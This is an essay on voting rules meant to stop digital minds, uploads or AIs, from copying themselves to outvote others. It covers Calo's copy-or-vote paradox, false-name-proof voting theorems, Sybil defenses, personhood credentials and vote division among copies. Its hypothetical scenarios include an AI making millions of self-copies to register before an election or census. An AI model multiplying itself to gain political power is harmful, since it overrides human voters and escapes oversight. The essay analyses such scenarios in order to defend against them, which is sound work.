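# Splitting votes among copies and other voting rules against manufactured digital voters

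## Copied voters and the rules proposed against them

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It may be an uploaded human, meaning a person whose brain has been scanned and reproduced in software, or an artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody has yet uploaded a human, and whether any AI has a mind is disputed. Even so, philosophers and lawyers have asked for more than a decade what would happen to elections if digital minds could vote. The main difficulty is that software is easy to copy. If every copy of a voter can also vote, someone with enough money could pay for enough copies to outvote everyone else.

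This discussion assumes that some digital minds would deserve a vote, perhaps because they were citizens before someone uploaded them, or because they have interests and abilities like those of human adults. Anyone who rejects that assumption needs no special rule, since an election office can decline to register software. Those who accept it can't easily avoid the problem of copied voters, because the reasons for giving the original mind a vote seem to apply to each duplicate as well.

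### How copying turns money into votes

A copy is a mind that someone makes by duplicating another mind's stored state, exactly or with alterations. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, count fast and exact reproduction among the most basic features of software, provided that there is hardware to run it on. The state of a program is in the end a long list of numbers. An operator saves the list, sends it to a second machine and starts the program there. How long this takes depends on the length of the list and the speed of the connection: a mind stored in a trillion bytes would cross a link that carries a hundred billion bytes a second in ten seconds. (How much storage a humanlike mind would need, nobody knows.)

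Shulman and Bostrom also note that a human pregnancy takes nine months and produces an infant, while a copied digital mind starts out fully formed. The supply of hardware would not limit the number of copies for long, because manufacturers can build more hardware as long as its economic output covers the cost of making it. Population growth that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one human lifetime.

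The creator of a digital mind is the person, firm or mind that causes it to exist. In fission, one mind becomes two or more, and merging is the reverse. A lineage is all the minds that descend from one starting mind, however much they have changed. Voter manufacture is the creation of minds to gain their votes. Copying is the most obvious method, though a firm might also design new minds from scratch to hold the political views it wants.

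Suppose 10,000 voters, some human and some digital, are divided 5,200 to 4,800 on a question. Before the vote, a digital mind in the minority makes 1,000 copies of herself. With no special rule, each copy gets one vote, so her side grows to 5,800 and wins with 52.7 percent of 11,000 votes, even though none of the original voters has changed her mind. She could have tied the vote with 400 copies and won it with 401.

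This result assumes that all the copies turn out and vote as she does. This is reasonable just after copying, since they share her memories and values and have the same ballot paper. The assumption weakens as the copies live separate lives, but she would still win by 5,501 to 5,499 if 299 of the 1,000 defected to the other side.

The majority could respond with copies of its own. Suppose that each extra vote costs *c*, that the minority spends *a* on copies and that the majority spends *b*. The minority then has 4,800 + *a*/*c* votes and the majority has 5,200 + *b*/*c*, so the minority wins whenever *a* − *b* is greater than 400*c*. To win, the minority must outspend the majority by more than $4,000 if a copy costs ten dollars, but by just over $40 if a copy costs ten cents. As the cost of a copy approaches zero, the views of the original 10,000 voters decide the outcome only when the two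 sides spend almost the same amount.

Copying voters to win an election resembles two familiar forms of cheating, but the usual defenses against those do not work against it. The first is vote buying, which the secret ballot hinders because the buyer cannot check how bribed voters voted and has to trust them. A copy needs no bribe or checking, because she votes for the attacker's side out of conviction. The second is the false-identity attack, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which one participant gains influence by taking part under many identities. Organizers can try to show that the extra identities have no real people behind them, but each of the 1,000 extra ballots here is assumed to come from a real mind with as good a claim to vote as the mind she was copied from.

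### From Calo's dilemma to a million duplicates

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2015) presented the problem as a choice between the right to copy oneself and the right to vote, and called it the "Copy or Vote Paradox." He imagined an AI that announces it has become self-aware, and nobody seems able to discredit the claim. The AI has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court called procreation one of the basic civil rights, so it claims a right to copy itself, the only way it knows to reproduce. The copies then argue that they should count toward representation in Congress, and eventually ask for a path to the vote. Calo thought beings able to copy themselves indefinitely would overwhelm the system of government if they held both rights, and he asked which one society should take away.

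Calo did not answer the question. He wrote in 2015 that little gave him confidence that AI would approach human intelligence in the foreseeable future, and he used the paradox mainly to criticize scholars who pick one manageable question about conscious machines and ignore the rest. He raised the problem again in 2017, when he described to The Boston Globe an AI that can produce 10 million versions of itself every second. At that rate, it would produce a billion potential voters in under two minutes.

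One response is to refuse both rights from the start. *Human Indignity* (2018), a paper critical of legal personhood for AI, supports refusal on the grounds that software that can reproduce almost without limit would quickly make human suffrage inconsequential if it had civil rights. This argument shows that equal votes and unrestricted copying cannot exist together, but it does not justify denying every digital mind a vote. The objection would lose most of its force if some rule removed the electoral gain from copying, and a digital mind that never copied itself would pose no such threat.

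Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, state the choice in a more general form. Once it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, they argue, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They offer this "very tentatively," along with several dozen other propositions, but it improves on Calo's version in two respects. It covers purpose-built voters as well as copies. It also leaves room for partial measures, because a society can modify the franchise without abolishing it for digital minds and can regulate creation without banning it. Bostrom and Shulman mention one such measure themselves. Copies that result from illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power, even if they have the same moral status as similar minds with a different origin, in order to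 reduce the incentive to make them. (Whether that would be fair to the copies is a separate matter.)

Societies also have other reasons to regulate the creation of digital minds. A universal basic income would become unaffordable if its recipients could reproduce without limit, and firms or states that create minds for profit may not care whether those minds have good lives. A society that admits digital minds might therefore control their numbers whatever it decides about elections, which would make some of the voting rules easier to enforce.

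The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya, an AI person who duplicates herself, in *Strange Intelligence*, a draft paper he excerpted in the post *New in Draft*. If the duplicate has no citizenship and no vote, she is not fully the equal of the original, and Schwitzgebel does not want people to create oppressed versions of themselves. But if duplicates are treated as equals and can vote, a wealthy AI could legally make a million of them just in time to register for the November elections.

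Schwitzgebel adds a variant in which the million duplicates appear on the day before the census. The United States distributes House seats by population, including residents who cannot vote. A state whose laws recognized the copies as residents but denied them a ballot could still gain seats from them, which would give its existing voters more influence. Calo's machine also asks to count for representation before it asks for suffrage. Rules about who may vote therefore do not address every way copying could shift political power.

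### Where the law stands

No jurisdiction is known to let an AI system vote, though this is based on the absence of reported cases, not on an official survey. In the United States, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws against AI personhood in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that these laws prevent government bodies from recognizing an AI as a legal person.

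Other states may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed House Bill 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. LegiPlex's bill-tracking page, *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* (2026), shows an April 1 referral as the latest step, with no enactment recorded by June. In late June, The Regulatory Review listed other bills pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Missouri's bill would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law and exclude them from the definition of a "person," according to the official summary of the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*.

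Sources conflict on whether Tennessee's Senate Bill 837, which excludes AI from legal personhood, has become law. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) includes it among the measures that Governor Bill Lee signed after the legislature adjourned on April 23. However, the same wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) lists it as awaiting his signature on April 26, and The Regulatory Review still counted it as pending two months later. Without confirmation from the state, it is safer to treat only the three earlier laws as settled.

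The sponsors do not seem to be motivated by fear of manufactured voters. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), Representative Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, compares AI to a hammer and says he wants to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. Still, laws of this kind would keep AIs off the electoral roll, since an entity that a state refuses to recognize as a person can hardly register to vote there. None of these laws has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law on separation-of-powers grounds, and the case was pending as of June.

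Tony Rost, who criticizes these laws in The Regulatory Review, accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. He also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Inner experience would not settle whether AI systems should vote, since young children have it and do not vote.

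A claim to the vote needs something more, which *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) suggests may be interests like those of a human adult. The paper describes Emma, an imagined AI with a cognitive makeup like an ordinary adult's. She lives under legal, political and economic rules like everyone else, but she cannot vote, own property or enter contracts of her own accord, and her developer forbids her to develop or express her own political views, to avoid angering its users. The paper argues that, given her interests, her exclusion looks like wrongful disenfranchisement. Because this argument depends heavily on her resemblance to a human adult, it would apply most easily to an uploaded citizen who had voted for years before the upload, and least easily to a system whose maker had chosen its political views.

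### Five rules and three questions

Proposals that let digital minds vote but remove the advantage of copying fall into five groups. Vote division splits a mind's original voting weight between it and its copies. A similarity discount gives a voter less weight the more it resembles other voters. Lineage rules give all minds descended from the same original a shared allowance of voting weight, however different they have become. A cap limits how many new voters any one creator may add. Waiting periods and maturity tests delay a new mind's first vote until it has existed for a set time or has shown that it can judge independently.

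Each of these rules relies on information that the authorities may be unable to get. To divide a vote, officials must know who is a copy of whom, which may require a provenance test to determine whether one model derives from another. To apply a cap, they must know who created each voter, and to apply a waiting period, they need a reliable date of creation. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine, report only whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of the visit. A rule that requires inspections on that scale is much more demanding than one that needs only a public register.

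Another test of a rule is how much one more vote costs an attacker once the rule is in force. With no rule, the attacker pays only to make a copy and run it long enough to cast a ballot. That may cost very little because, as Schwitzgebel observes, someone who wants many duplicates could save money by running them slowly. A rule must raise the cost above what the election is worth to the attacker, though it need not make cheating impossible. The calculation must include ways around the rule. A cap of ten voters per creator, for example, does little if the attacker can cheaply recruit straw creators, people who lend their names so that someone else can exceed the limit.

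The remaining test concerns small differences between copies. An attacker who knows officials are looking for duplicates can give each copy a new name, a different hobby or a few altered memories while leaving its political opinions alone. Such superficial variation is easy to add and doesn't change how the copy votes. Schwitzgebel points out that directed or random changes blur the line between duplicating a mind and creating a new one. Exact duplication is at one end of a continuum, and slowly raising an AI child is at the other. Any rule that applies only to copies must draw a line somewhere on that continuum, and an attacker will probably create her voters just beyond it.

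## Why counting the ballots differently is not enough

All five rules require officials to find out where a voter came from. It would be simpler to leave the electoral roll alone and count the ballots in a way that stops extra votes from one source from affecting the result. Economists and computer scientists have looked for such a method since the 2000s, because anyone with several email addresses can similarly vote several times in an online poll. They have found methods that meet their own criteria, but each gives up much of what makes an election worth holding.

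### Counting rules that extra votes cannot sway

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proved the central result in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008). He considered rules that take unsigned ballots and give each option a probability of winning, and he imposed three conditions. A rule is neutral if it treats the options alike. It satisfies participation if no voter ever does better by not voting. It is false-name-proof if no voter ever does better by voting more than once.

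With two options, A and B, these conditions force a fair coin toss whenever each option has at least one vote. Participation means that another vote for A can never lower A's chance of winning. False-name-proofness means that once A has one vote, another can never raise that chance, since otherwise the person who cast the first vote would gain by casting the second. Votes after the first therefore don't change A's chance, and the same is true for B. A result of 5,200 to 4,800 must then give the same probabilities as a result of 1 to 1, where neutrality requires each option to have an equal chance.

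This argument applies to every vote except a unanimous one. The rule that follows the voters most closely therefore lets a unanimous choice win and decides every other case by coin toss. In *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) check that extra votes don't help a voter who prefers A. If nobody else votes for B, her single vote makes A win. If the others have voted for both options, the result is a coin toss whatever she does. If everyone else has voted for B, her one vote forces a coin toss and a second vote adds nothing.

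Majority rule fails the test. In Conitzer and Yokoo's example, one voter prefers A and two prefer B, so the first voter can make A win by voting three times. Choosing the winner from one randomly drawn ballot also fails, though less dramatically. In the electorate of 10,000, this rule gives the minority a 48 percent chance of winning. Adding 1,000 copies raises that chance to 52.7 percent, and each further copy raises it more.

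Under the unanimity rule, the digital mind who makes 1,000 copies of herself gains nothing, because a coin toss decides the vote whether or not she copies herself. But the majority of 5,200 no longer decides the result either. Even if 9,999 voters agreed and one did not, the vote would still go to a coin toss. With more than two options, the best available rule is even worse. Officials draw two options at random, without looking at the ballots, and apply the unanimity rule to that pair. If there are ten options and every voter ranks the same one first, that option wins only one time in five.

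Conitzer's version of false-name-proofness may be stricter than necessary here, because it also covers extra votes that differ from one another, and a mind and her fresh copies would all fill in the same ballot. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) weakens the condition to rule out only gains from repeating an identical vote. For rules that never use chance, this hardly improves the result.

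Their key proof starts with two voters who have exactly the same preferences. False-name-proofness means that the first voter likes the result without the second ballot at least as much as the result with it. Participation means that the second voter likes the result with her ballot at least as much as the result without it. Since both voters rank the outcomes identically and without ties, the two results must be the same. A repeated ballot can therefore never change the result, and Bonifacio and Fioravanti then show that no rule of this kind can also be neutral.

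The proof holds whether the second voter is a copy or a stranger who happens to agree. Vote counters see only the ballots, so any method that ignores the copy must also ignore the stranger.

### Making each extra vote expensive

Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, studied what happens when extra votes cost something. In their model, a voter gains 1 if her side wins and 0 if it loses. Her first vote is free, and each further vote costs *c*, measured as a share of what winning is worth to her.

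A rule can now take the number of votes into account, provided that no single vote changes the result too much. In a tie, each side has a 1/2 chance of winning. Each additional vote may raise a side's chance by up to *c*, because nobody profits from paying *c* for a gain of *c* or less. If A leads and both sides have some votes, the most responsive rule gives A a 1/2 + *c*(*x* − *y*) probability of winning, up to a maximum of 1, where *x* and *y* are the votes for A and B. If *c* is 0.15, for example, a lead of one vote gives A a 65 percent chance, and a lead of four makes A certain to win.

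In the electorate of 10,000, the majority leads by 400 votes, so it wins for certain if *c* is at least 1/800. Suppose winning is worth $8,000 to the digital mind in the minority. Copies must then cost at least $10 each to remove her incentive to make them. At exactly $10, she could guarantee victory with 800 copies, but they would cost $8,000, so she would gain nothing. If copies cost ten cents instead, officials must use a much smaller *c* to remove the incentive, and the majority's chance of winning falls to 50.5 percent.

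Wagman and Conitzer also prove that if *c* stays fixed while the number of voters grows, the probability that their rule picks the true majority's choice approaches 1. The rule leaves the result to chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2*c*), and such narrow leads are rare in a large electorate. This is a real improvement on the coin toss for online polls, where opening another account always takes a little effort.

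It is less reassuring about digital minds, because *c* has to be low enough to cover the most determined attacker. Wagman and Conitzer assume only that every voter faces a cost of at least *c*, but this cost is measured relative to the prize, so it is lower for someone with more at stake. If a voter stands to gain $10 million from the result and copies cost ten cents each, *c* is one hundred-millionth. A majority of 5,200 to 4,800 would then have a 50.0004 percent chance of winning.

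Supporters can also pool their money. If 4,800 people split the cost of an extra vote, each pays a tiny fraction but gets the whole benefit of winning. Wagman and Conitzer work out the best rule that also resists pooling. Under it, when a side with *k* votes gains one more, its chance of winning may rise by at most *c*/*k*. Suppose *c* is one half, meaning that an extra vote costs half of what winning is worth to a voter. The rule for lone attackers is then ordinary majority rule, but the rule that resists pooling gives the 5,200 only a 54 percent chance. Political parties already raise money from people who want the same result, so elections should be planned with pooling in mind. Officials could try to raise *c*, for instance by making new voters wait, but they would have to raise it a great deal.

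### Favoring the status quo

Another way around Conitzer's result is to give up neutrality. Many votes decide whether to change something, such as a law, and a community may reasonably think it worse to let intruders force a change than to let them prevent one. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) build a voting rule on this preference in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*. They assume that some voters are false identities and that nobody can tell which.

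Let σ be the number of false identities as a share of all voters. Under their rule, a proposal passes only if it receives more than 1/2 + σ/2 of all the votes. This threshold assumes the worst case, in which every false identity supports the proposal. Those votes and the votes of half the genuine voters add up to σ + (1 − σ)/2 = 1/2 + σ/2 of the total, so a proposal that gets more than this must have the support of most of the genuine voters.

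Suppose that the minority of 4,800 wants to change a law and that its 1,000 extra ballots come from false identities. Then σ, the share of false identities, is 1,000/11,000, or 1/11, and the proposal needs more than 6/11 of the votes, which is more than 6,000. It gets 5,800 and fails, as it should. But this result depends on the estimate of σ. If officials had estimated it at 5 percent, the threshold would have been 5,775 votes and the proposal would have passed.

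Shahaf and colleagues suggest that officials estimate σ by examining a random sample of voters and adding a margin of safety. The margin can also block a genuine majority. If officials allowed for a share of 1/11 and nobody had cheated, a majority of 5,200 out of 10,000 would fall about 250 votes short of changing anything.

The rule also protects voters only against unwanted changes to the law, and false identities can still block changes that most genuine voters want. If the 5,200 want to change the law and the 1,000 false identities join the 4,800 in opposing it, the proposal gets 5,200 of 11,000 votes and fails. It would need the support of more than 6,000 of the 10,000 genuine voters. The required share of genuine voters rises with σ, and once false identities make up a third of all voters, even unanimous genuine voters cannot change anything. In this electorate, someone who wanted to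 keep the existing laws could block every change with 5,000 false identities, which would cost $500 at ten cents each.

These calculations assume that everyone votes. When many genuine voters stay at home, false identities make up a larger share of the ballots than of the roll. To address this, Meir, Talmon and colleagues (2022), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout*, add virtual votes for the status quo and measure how much power to make changes the community gives up in return for safety. But some decisions have no status quo to favor. If a president cannot run again, somebody new must take office, and favoring the status quo does not determine who.

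### Proving that each voter is someone different

If no counting rule can make extra identities harmless without unacceptable drawbacks, officials have to keep them off the roll or find them afterwards. They may not need to check every voter. For an election between two options, Conitzer and Yokoo suggest asking for identification only from voters on the winning side, and only from one more of them than the losing side has in total. Anyone who voted under several names can confirm only one. Officials delete any of these names that nobody confirms and count again, repeating the process until the winning side has more confirmed voters than the losing side has votes.

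This works only if somebody can confirm identities. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that participants in a large computer network cannot do so for themselves. He imagined computers that have no central authority and know one another only through the messages they exchange. Such a computer can test another by demanding something that a single participant could not do twice at the same time, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit or storing a large amount of random data.

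Douceur found several ways to defeat such tests. An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 1,000 participants, because the test must be easy enough for the weakest to pass. If the tests take place at different times, an attacker with modest resources can use the same resources for one identity after another. If the tests measure computing speed, the attacker can do this without limit. Vouching doesn't solve the problem, because if five existing members can admit a newcomer, five colluding members can admit as many invented newcomers as they like. He concluded that participants could rule out false identities only if everyone had nearly equal resources, all identities were tested simultaneously, and each newcomer needed more vouchers than there were dishonest members, and that large systems never meet these conditions.

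Tests of this kind are particularly unsuitable for an electorate that includes digital minds, because they measure computing power, which is what a wealthy attacker can most easily buy. A firm with 1,000 machines would pass whether it ran 1,000 minds on them or none.

The remaining option is to have a trusted authority certify voters. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* identifies such certification as the only approach that could eliminate false identities completely, but adds that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each applicant gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority must also cancel lost or stolen certificates.

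Proof-of-personhood schemes try to do this checking without destroying anonymity. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that shows its holder is human and reveals nothing else about her. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one. When the holder signs up for an online service, she uses a zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic method of proving a statement without disclosing the information behind it) to show that she has a valid credential without revealing which one. She appears under a pseudonym specific to that service, so she cannot use the credential to sign up twice, and neither the issuer nor other services can trace what she does there.

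Adler and colleagues base the scheme on their claim that AI systems can neither pass as people offline nor break the best cryptography. An issuer might therefore require applicants to appear in person or present a physical document. Some designs use biometrics, but the scheme does not require them. Another paper with the same main title, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes using iris patterns to establish that each applicant is unique.

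An election would need stricter limits than an online forum. Adler and colleagues favor several issuers so that no single body controls who can take part online, but each issuer's limit applies only to its own credentials. Someone with credentials from three issuers could vote three times if the election office accepted all of them. The office would have to choose one issuer or find a way to match applicants across all of them, which would weaken the privacy the scheme is meant to protect. Still, for a human electorate these are ordinary administrative problems, and countries with reliable civil registers already deal with most of them.

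### When the extra voter is real

Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, and they say this implies no view on whether future AI systems could be moral or legal persons. Their credential would stop copied voters, but only by excluding every digital mind, including a citizen who had voted for forty years before her upload and no longer has an iris to scan. A society that wanted to keep her on the roll would need an issuer that checked something else, perhaps that a mind really exists behind the application and does not already hold a credential.

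A copy could pass both checks honestly. She runs on her own hardware, she has had her own experiences since she was copied, and nobody has issued her a credential. But if the original kept the secret key to her credential in memory, the copy knows it too. Both would then appear to the election office under the same pseudonym, and only one could vote with it. The copy could reply that the key belongs to someone else and ask for her own, and the election office could not use cryptography to decide whether she should get one.

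The other defenses have the same problem. Suppose the minority wins by 5,800 to 5,200, and officials then use Conitzer and Yokoo's partial check, asking 5,201 of the winning voters to identify themselves. If the 1,000 extra voters are false identities, only 4,800 people cast the winning votes, so at least 401 requests go unanswered. After enough rounds of checking, the majority wins. If the extra voters are copies, all 5,201 answer and the result stands.

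Conitzer and Yokoo also discuss a defense that relies on friendships. An attacker can link her fake accounts to one another, but strangers refuse their friend requests, so officials can exclude accounts that connect to the rest of the network only through her. But a copy remembers all the original's friends, and some of them may well regard the copy as a friend too.

The status quo rule's formula depends on σ, the share of false identities, so officials have to decide whether copies belong in that share. If they do, σ is 1/11 and the minority's proposal fails with 5,800 votes. If not, σ is zero, the threshold drops to a simple majority and the same 5,800 votes are enough. Sampling more voters would not settle the question, because officials could know everything about how each copy came to exist and still disagree about whether to classify her as a false identity.

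Every defense against false identities is meant to recover the actual number of people who took part. If the 11,000 ballots came from 10,000 people, deleting the surplus wrongs nobody. But if the extra ballots came from copied minds, 11,000 people voted once each, and deleting 1,000 of those ballots would disenfranchise 1,000 people. Officials would need a reason other than fraud, because none of the copies lied about who she was.

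Copies also differ from false identities in practical ways. A false identity always votes as its owner directs, whereas a copy may eventually defect. An attacker can abandon a false identity after the election at no cost, but a copy needs hardware for as long as she lives and may expect to vote in the next election.

Manufactured voters remain a threat to the majority even if each one is a real person. But human electorates also gain many like-minded voters when parents raise children who share their politics or when immigrants become citizens, and nobody proposes deciding elections by coin toss to keep these new votes from having an effect. Anyone who wants to treat copies differently must justify it by how the copies came to exist, such as whose stored state they started from or who paid for them, and ballots do not record that.

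## Dividing one vote among a mind and its copies

Vote division relies on a record of where each voter came from, which an electoral roll could hold but a ballot could not. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the rule in a single sentence. They argue that if humans could produce any number of exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones." One possible change would require the creator of the duplicates to share her voting power with them. If people would accept this rule for humans, Shulman and Bostrom think it may be acceptable for digital minds too.

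An earlier version comes from the online forum LessWrong, where Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked in 2013 how democracy might work among uploaded humans. In the comments under his post, *Ideas wanted*, one reader proposed that everyone keep their current vote and that anyone who makes a copy, "electronic or flesh," divide her voting power with it. Total voting power then never changes. If copies start with the same opinions as the original, the balance between parties shifts only when someone changes her mind.

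### Who gets which share

Suppose the digital mind in the minority makes her 1,000 copies all at once and officials divide her one vote equally among the 1,001 minds, giving each 1/1,001 of a vote. They and the other 4,799 members of the minority have 4,800 votes in total, so the majority still wins by 5,200 to 4,800. The result would be the same if she made a million copies. The rule also works if the copies disagree. If 300 of the 1,001 changed sides, the result would be about 5,200.3 to 4,799.7.

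Equal shares are harder to define when copying happens in stages. Suppose a mind copies itself once, and the two resulting minds, Ann and Beth, have half a vote each and come to disagree about politics. Beth then makes eight copies of herself. If officials recalculate equal shares for all ten minds, Beth's side has nine tenths of the vote and Ann has one tenth. Beth has gained weight at Ann's expense, although the total is still one vote. To prevent this, officials must divide only the weight of the mind that copies itself. Ann then keeps her half, while Beth and her eight copies have an eighteenth each. Under this rule, copying gains a mind no weight against others in the group or against outsiders, but the ten minds no longer have equal votes.

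Another version lets the original decide how to divide her vote. She could give a large share to a copy who will live independently for decades and a tiny one to a copy who will exist for an afternoon's work. But she could also keep the whole vote and create 1,000 people with none, so the law would probably have to set a minimum share. It would also have to make her choose before copying. Another commenter under Armstrong's post argued that uploads have no reason to treat one of the resulting minds as the original, and both would remember being the person entitled to choose.

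Officials could instead give the whole group one ballot to cast jointly. If the members decide by majority, 501 of the 1,001 control the entire vote and the other 500 have no influence, whereas equal shares would split the vote almost evenly. Two copies who disagree would have to toss a coin or abstain. Still, a joint ballot avoids fractions, which can weaken ballot secrecy. If only one group on the roll has 1,001 members, anyone who sees a ballot worth 1/1,001 of a vote knows it came from that group. To prevent this, officials would need a counting method that adds encrypted weights and reveals only the totals.

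### Why the rule cannot count minds

All these versions work because they make voting weight proportional to entitlement. Give each voter now on the roll one unit of entitlement, and let a mind that copies itself divide its units among the resulting minds. Let *f*(*x*) be the voting weight of a mind with *x* units. If a mind with one unit becomes *n* minds with equal shares, their total weight is *n* × *f*(1/*n*). Copying must not change the total, so *n* × *f*(1/*n*) = *f*(1), and therefore *f*(1/*n*) = *f*(1)/*n*. A mind with *m*/*n* units could likewise become *m* minds with 1/*n* each, so *f*(*m*/*n*) = (*m*/*n*) × *f*(1), which means that weight must be proportional to entitlement.

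A rule that counts minds gives each mind the same weight, *k*, however many units it has. If copying turns one mind into *n* minds, their total weight is *nk* instead of *k*, so copying increases the total unless *k* is zero.

Economists reached the same result by studying bankruptcy. When a firm cannot pay its debts, a court has to divide what is left among creditors with claims of different sizes. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, looked for rules under which creditors cannot gain by merging their claims and no creditor can gain by inventing dummy creditors and splitting a claim among them. They proved that if there may be three or more creditors and the rule pays out everything available, only division in proportion to claims achieves this. (They also need a mild technical condition to exclude some badly behaved mathematical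 functions.)

Their paper also helps explain why one person, one vote has worked for humans. Paying every creditor the same amount is safe as long as the list of creditors is fixed, because moving claims among them doesn't change anyone's payment. It fails once a creditor can add names to the list. One person, one vote is an equal division of this kind, and human electorates are close to a fixed list because producing another adult voter takes about eighteen years.

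Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) proved a similar theorem about Bitcoin in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*. Bitcoin's operators, called miners, contribute computing power and compete for a reward, and each miner's expected reward is proportional to her share of the computing power. They showed that this is the only rule that ignores miners' names, hands out the whole reward, and gives miners no reason either to split into several accounts or to pool their machines and share the proceeds proportionally.

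For the main step of the proof, suppose the miners have *m* units of computing power in total. If each miner had one unit, each would have to receive 1/*m* of the reward, because the rule must reward identical miners equally. Now suppose one miner has *h* units. If the rule gave her more than *h*/*m*, *h* miners with one unit each would gain by joining together. If it gave her less, she would gain by splitting into *h* accounts. She must therefore receive exactly *h*/*m*.

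This leaves little room for compromise. A legislature that disliked giving copies such small votes might instead weight each vote by the square root of the mind's entitlement, one of the alternatives that Chen and colleagues consider for miners. A mind and its one copy, each entitled to half a unit, would then have about 0.71 of a vote each, or 1.41 together. If 966 members of the minority made one copy each, they would gain just over 400 votes and win the election. With no rule they would need 401 copies, so at ten cents a copy the compromise only raises the price of winning from about $40 to about $97.

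Basing weight on the square of the entitlement has the opposite fault. Copying would then reduce a mind's votes, since a mind and its copy, each entitled to half a vote, would get a quarter of a vote each. But two full voters who merged would have four votes instead of two. If 402 members of the minority merged in pairs, their side would win by 5,202 to 5,200.

Proportionality allows any unit that copying can't create. Computing power meets this condition, as Bitcoin demonstrates, and so does money, but weighting votes by either would let a rich attacker buy the election, which the rule is supposed to prevent. Vote division instead uses a right that the state grants once and that copies can only inherit, so it doesn't determine how much weight to give a mind with no original.

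A great advantage of dividing the vote is that officials do not have to decide how many people a group of copies contains. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that "one person, one vote" assumes the state can easily count people. It finds no clear answer to how many persons make up an AI system that can copy itself at will and merge with its copies. Shulman and Bostrom likewise leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. The answer does not affect the election result if the copies share one vote, though it may matter a great deal to them when they ask for a full vote each.

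### Equal weight and unequal power

In a small body such as a council or a company board, a member that splits its weight between two identities may change its power, even though its total weight stays the same. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) studied this effect in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, measuring power with the Shapley-Shubik index. If members join a coalition one at a time, a member's index is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival brings the coalition's weight up to the quota, the weight needed to win.

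Suppose three members have a weight of 2 each and the quota is 6. Every proposal needs all three, so whoever joins last is decisive, and each has an index of 1/3. If one member splits into two with a weight of 1 each, every proposal needs all four members, so each half has a veto. Each member now has an index of 1/4, so the two halves have 1/2 between them.

With a quota of 5, the same split has the opposite effect. Before the split, all three members must agree, because any two have only 4 votes, so each again has an index of 1/3. After the split, the two members with a weight of 2 need only one of the halves. A half is decisive only if it joins third and the other half joins last, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders. Each half therefore has an index of 1/12, and together they have 1/6. With a quota of 4, the halves together keep the original index of 1/3.

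Aziz and colleagues prove that these are the extreme cases for a body of three. In a body of *n* members, splitting in two can multiply a member's index by as little as 2/(*n* + 1) or as much as 2*n*/(*n* + 1). Splitting into more copies can have a larger effect. In that body of three, under unanimity, a member who split into ten would hold ten of the twelve vetoes and have an index of 5/6.

Whether this matters depends on how the copies behave. The index treats every order as equally likely, as if the two copies decided separately. If they always vote together, the same proposals pass as before. But power indices can also describe bargaining, and a copy with a veto can demand something in exchange for her consent even if she secretly agrees with the other copy.

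Whether splitting increases a member's power also depends on the index used to measure it. The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions in which a member's support is decisive and divides by the total for all members. Aziz and colleagues give the example of a body with weights of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 5. If the largest member splits into two members of weight 1, its combined Shapley-Shubik index falls from 2/5 to 1/3, but its combined Banzhaf index rises from 5/17 to 1/3. Aziz and colleagues also prove that finding out whether a helpful split exists can be extremely hard in a large body, though a laptop could do it for a council of seven.

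None of this threatens the 10,000 voters in the example, because each has an index of 1/10,000 and cannot quite double it by splitting in two. Legislatures and boards need a rule in addition to vote division, such as a joint ballot, which keeps the number of independent vetoes fixed.

### Deletion and merging

When a copy dies, officials have to decide what happens to her share of the vote. If it lapses, a mind who makes 1,000 copies for a day's work and deletes them in the evening would have 1/1,001 of a vote for the rest of her life. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could cause digital minds to be erased very often, so such losses might be common.

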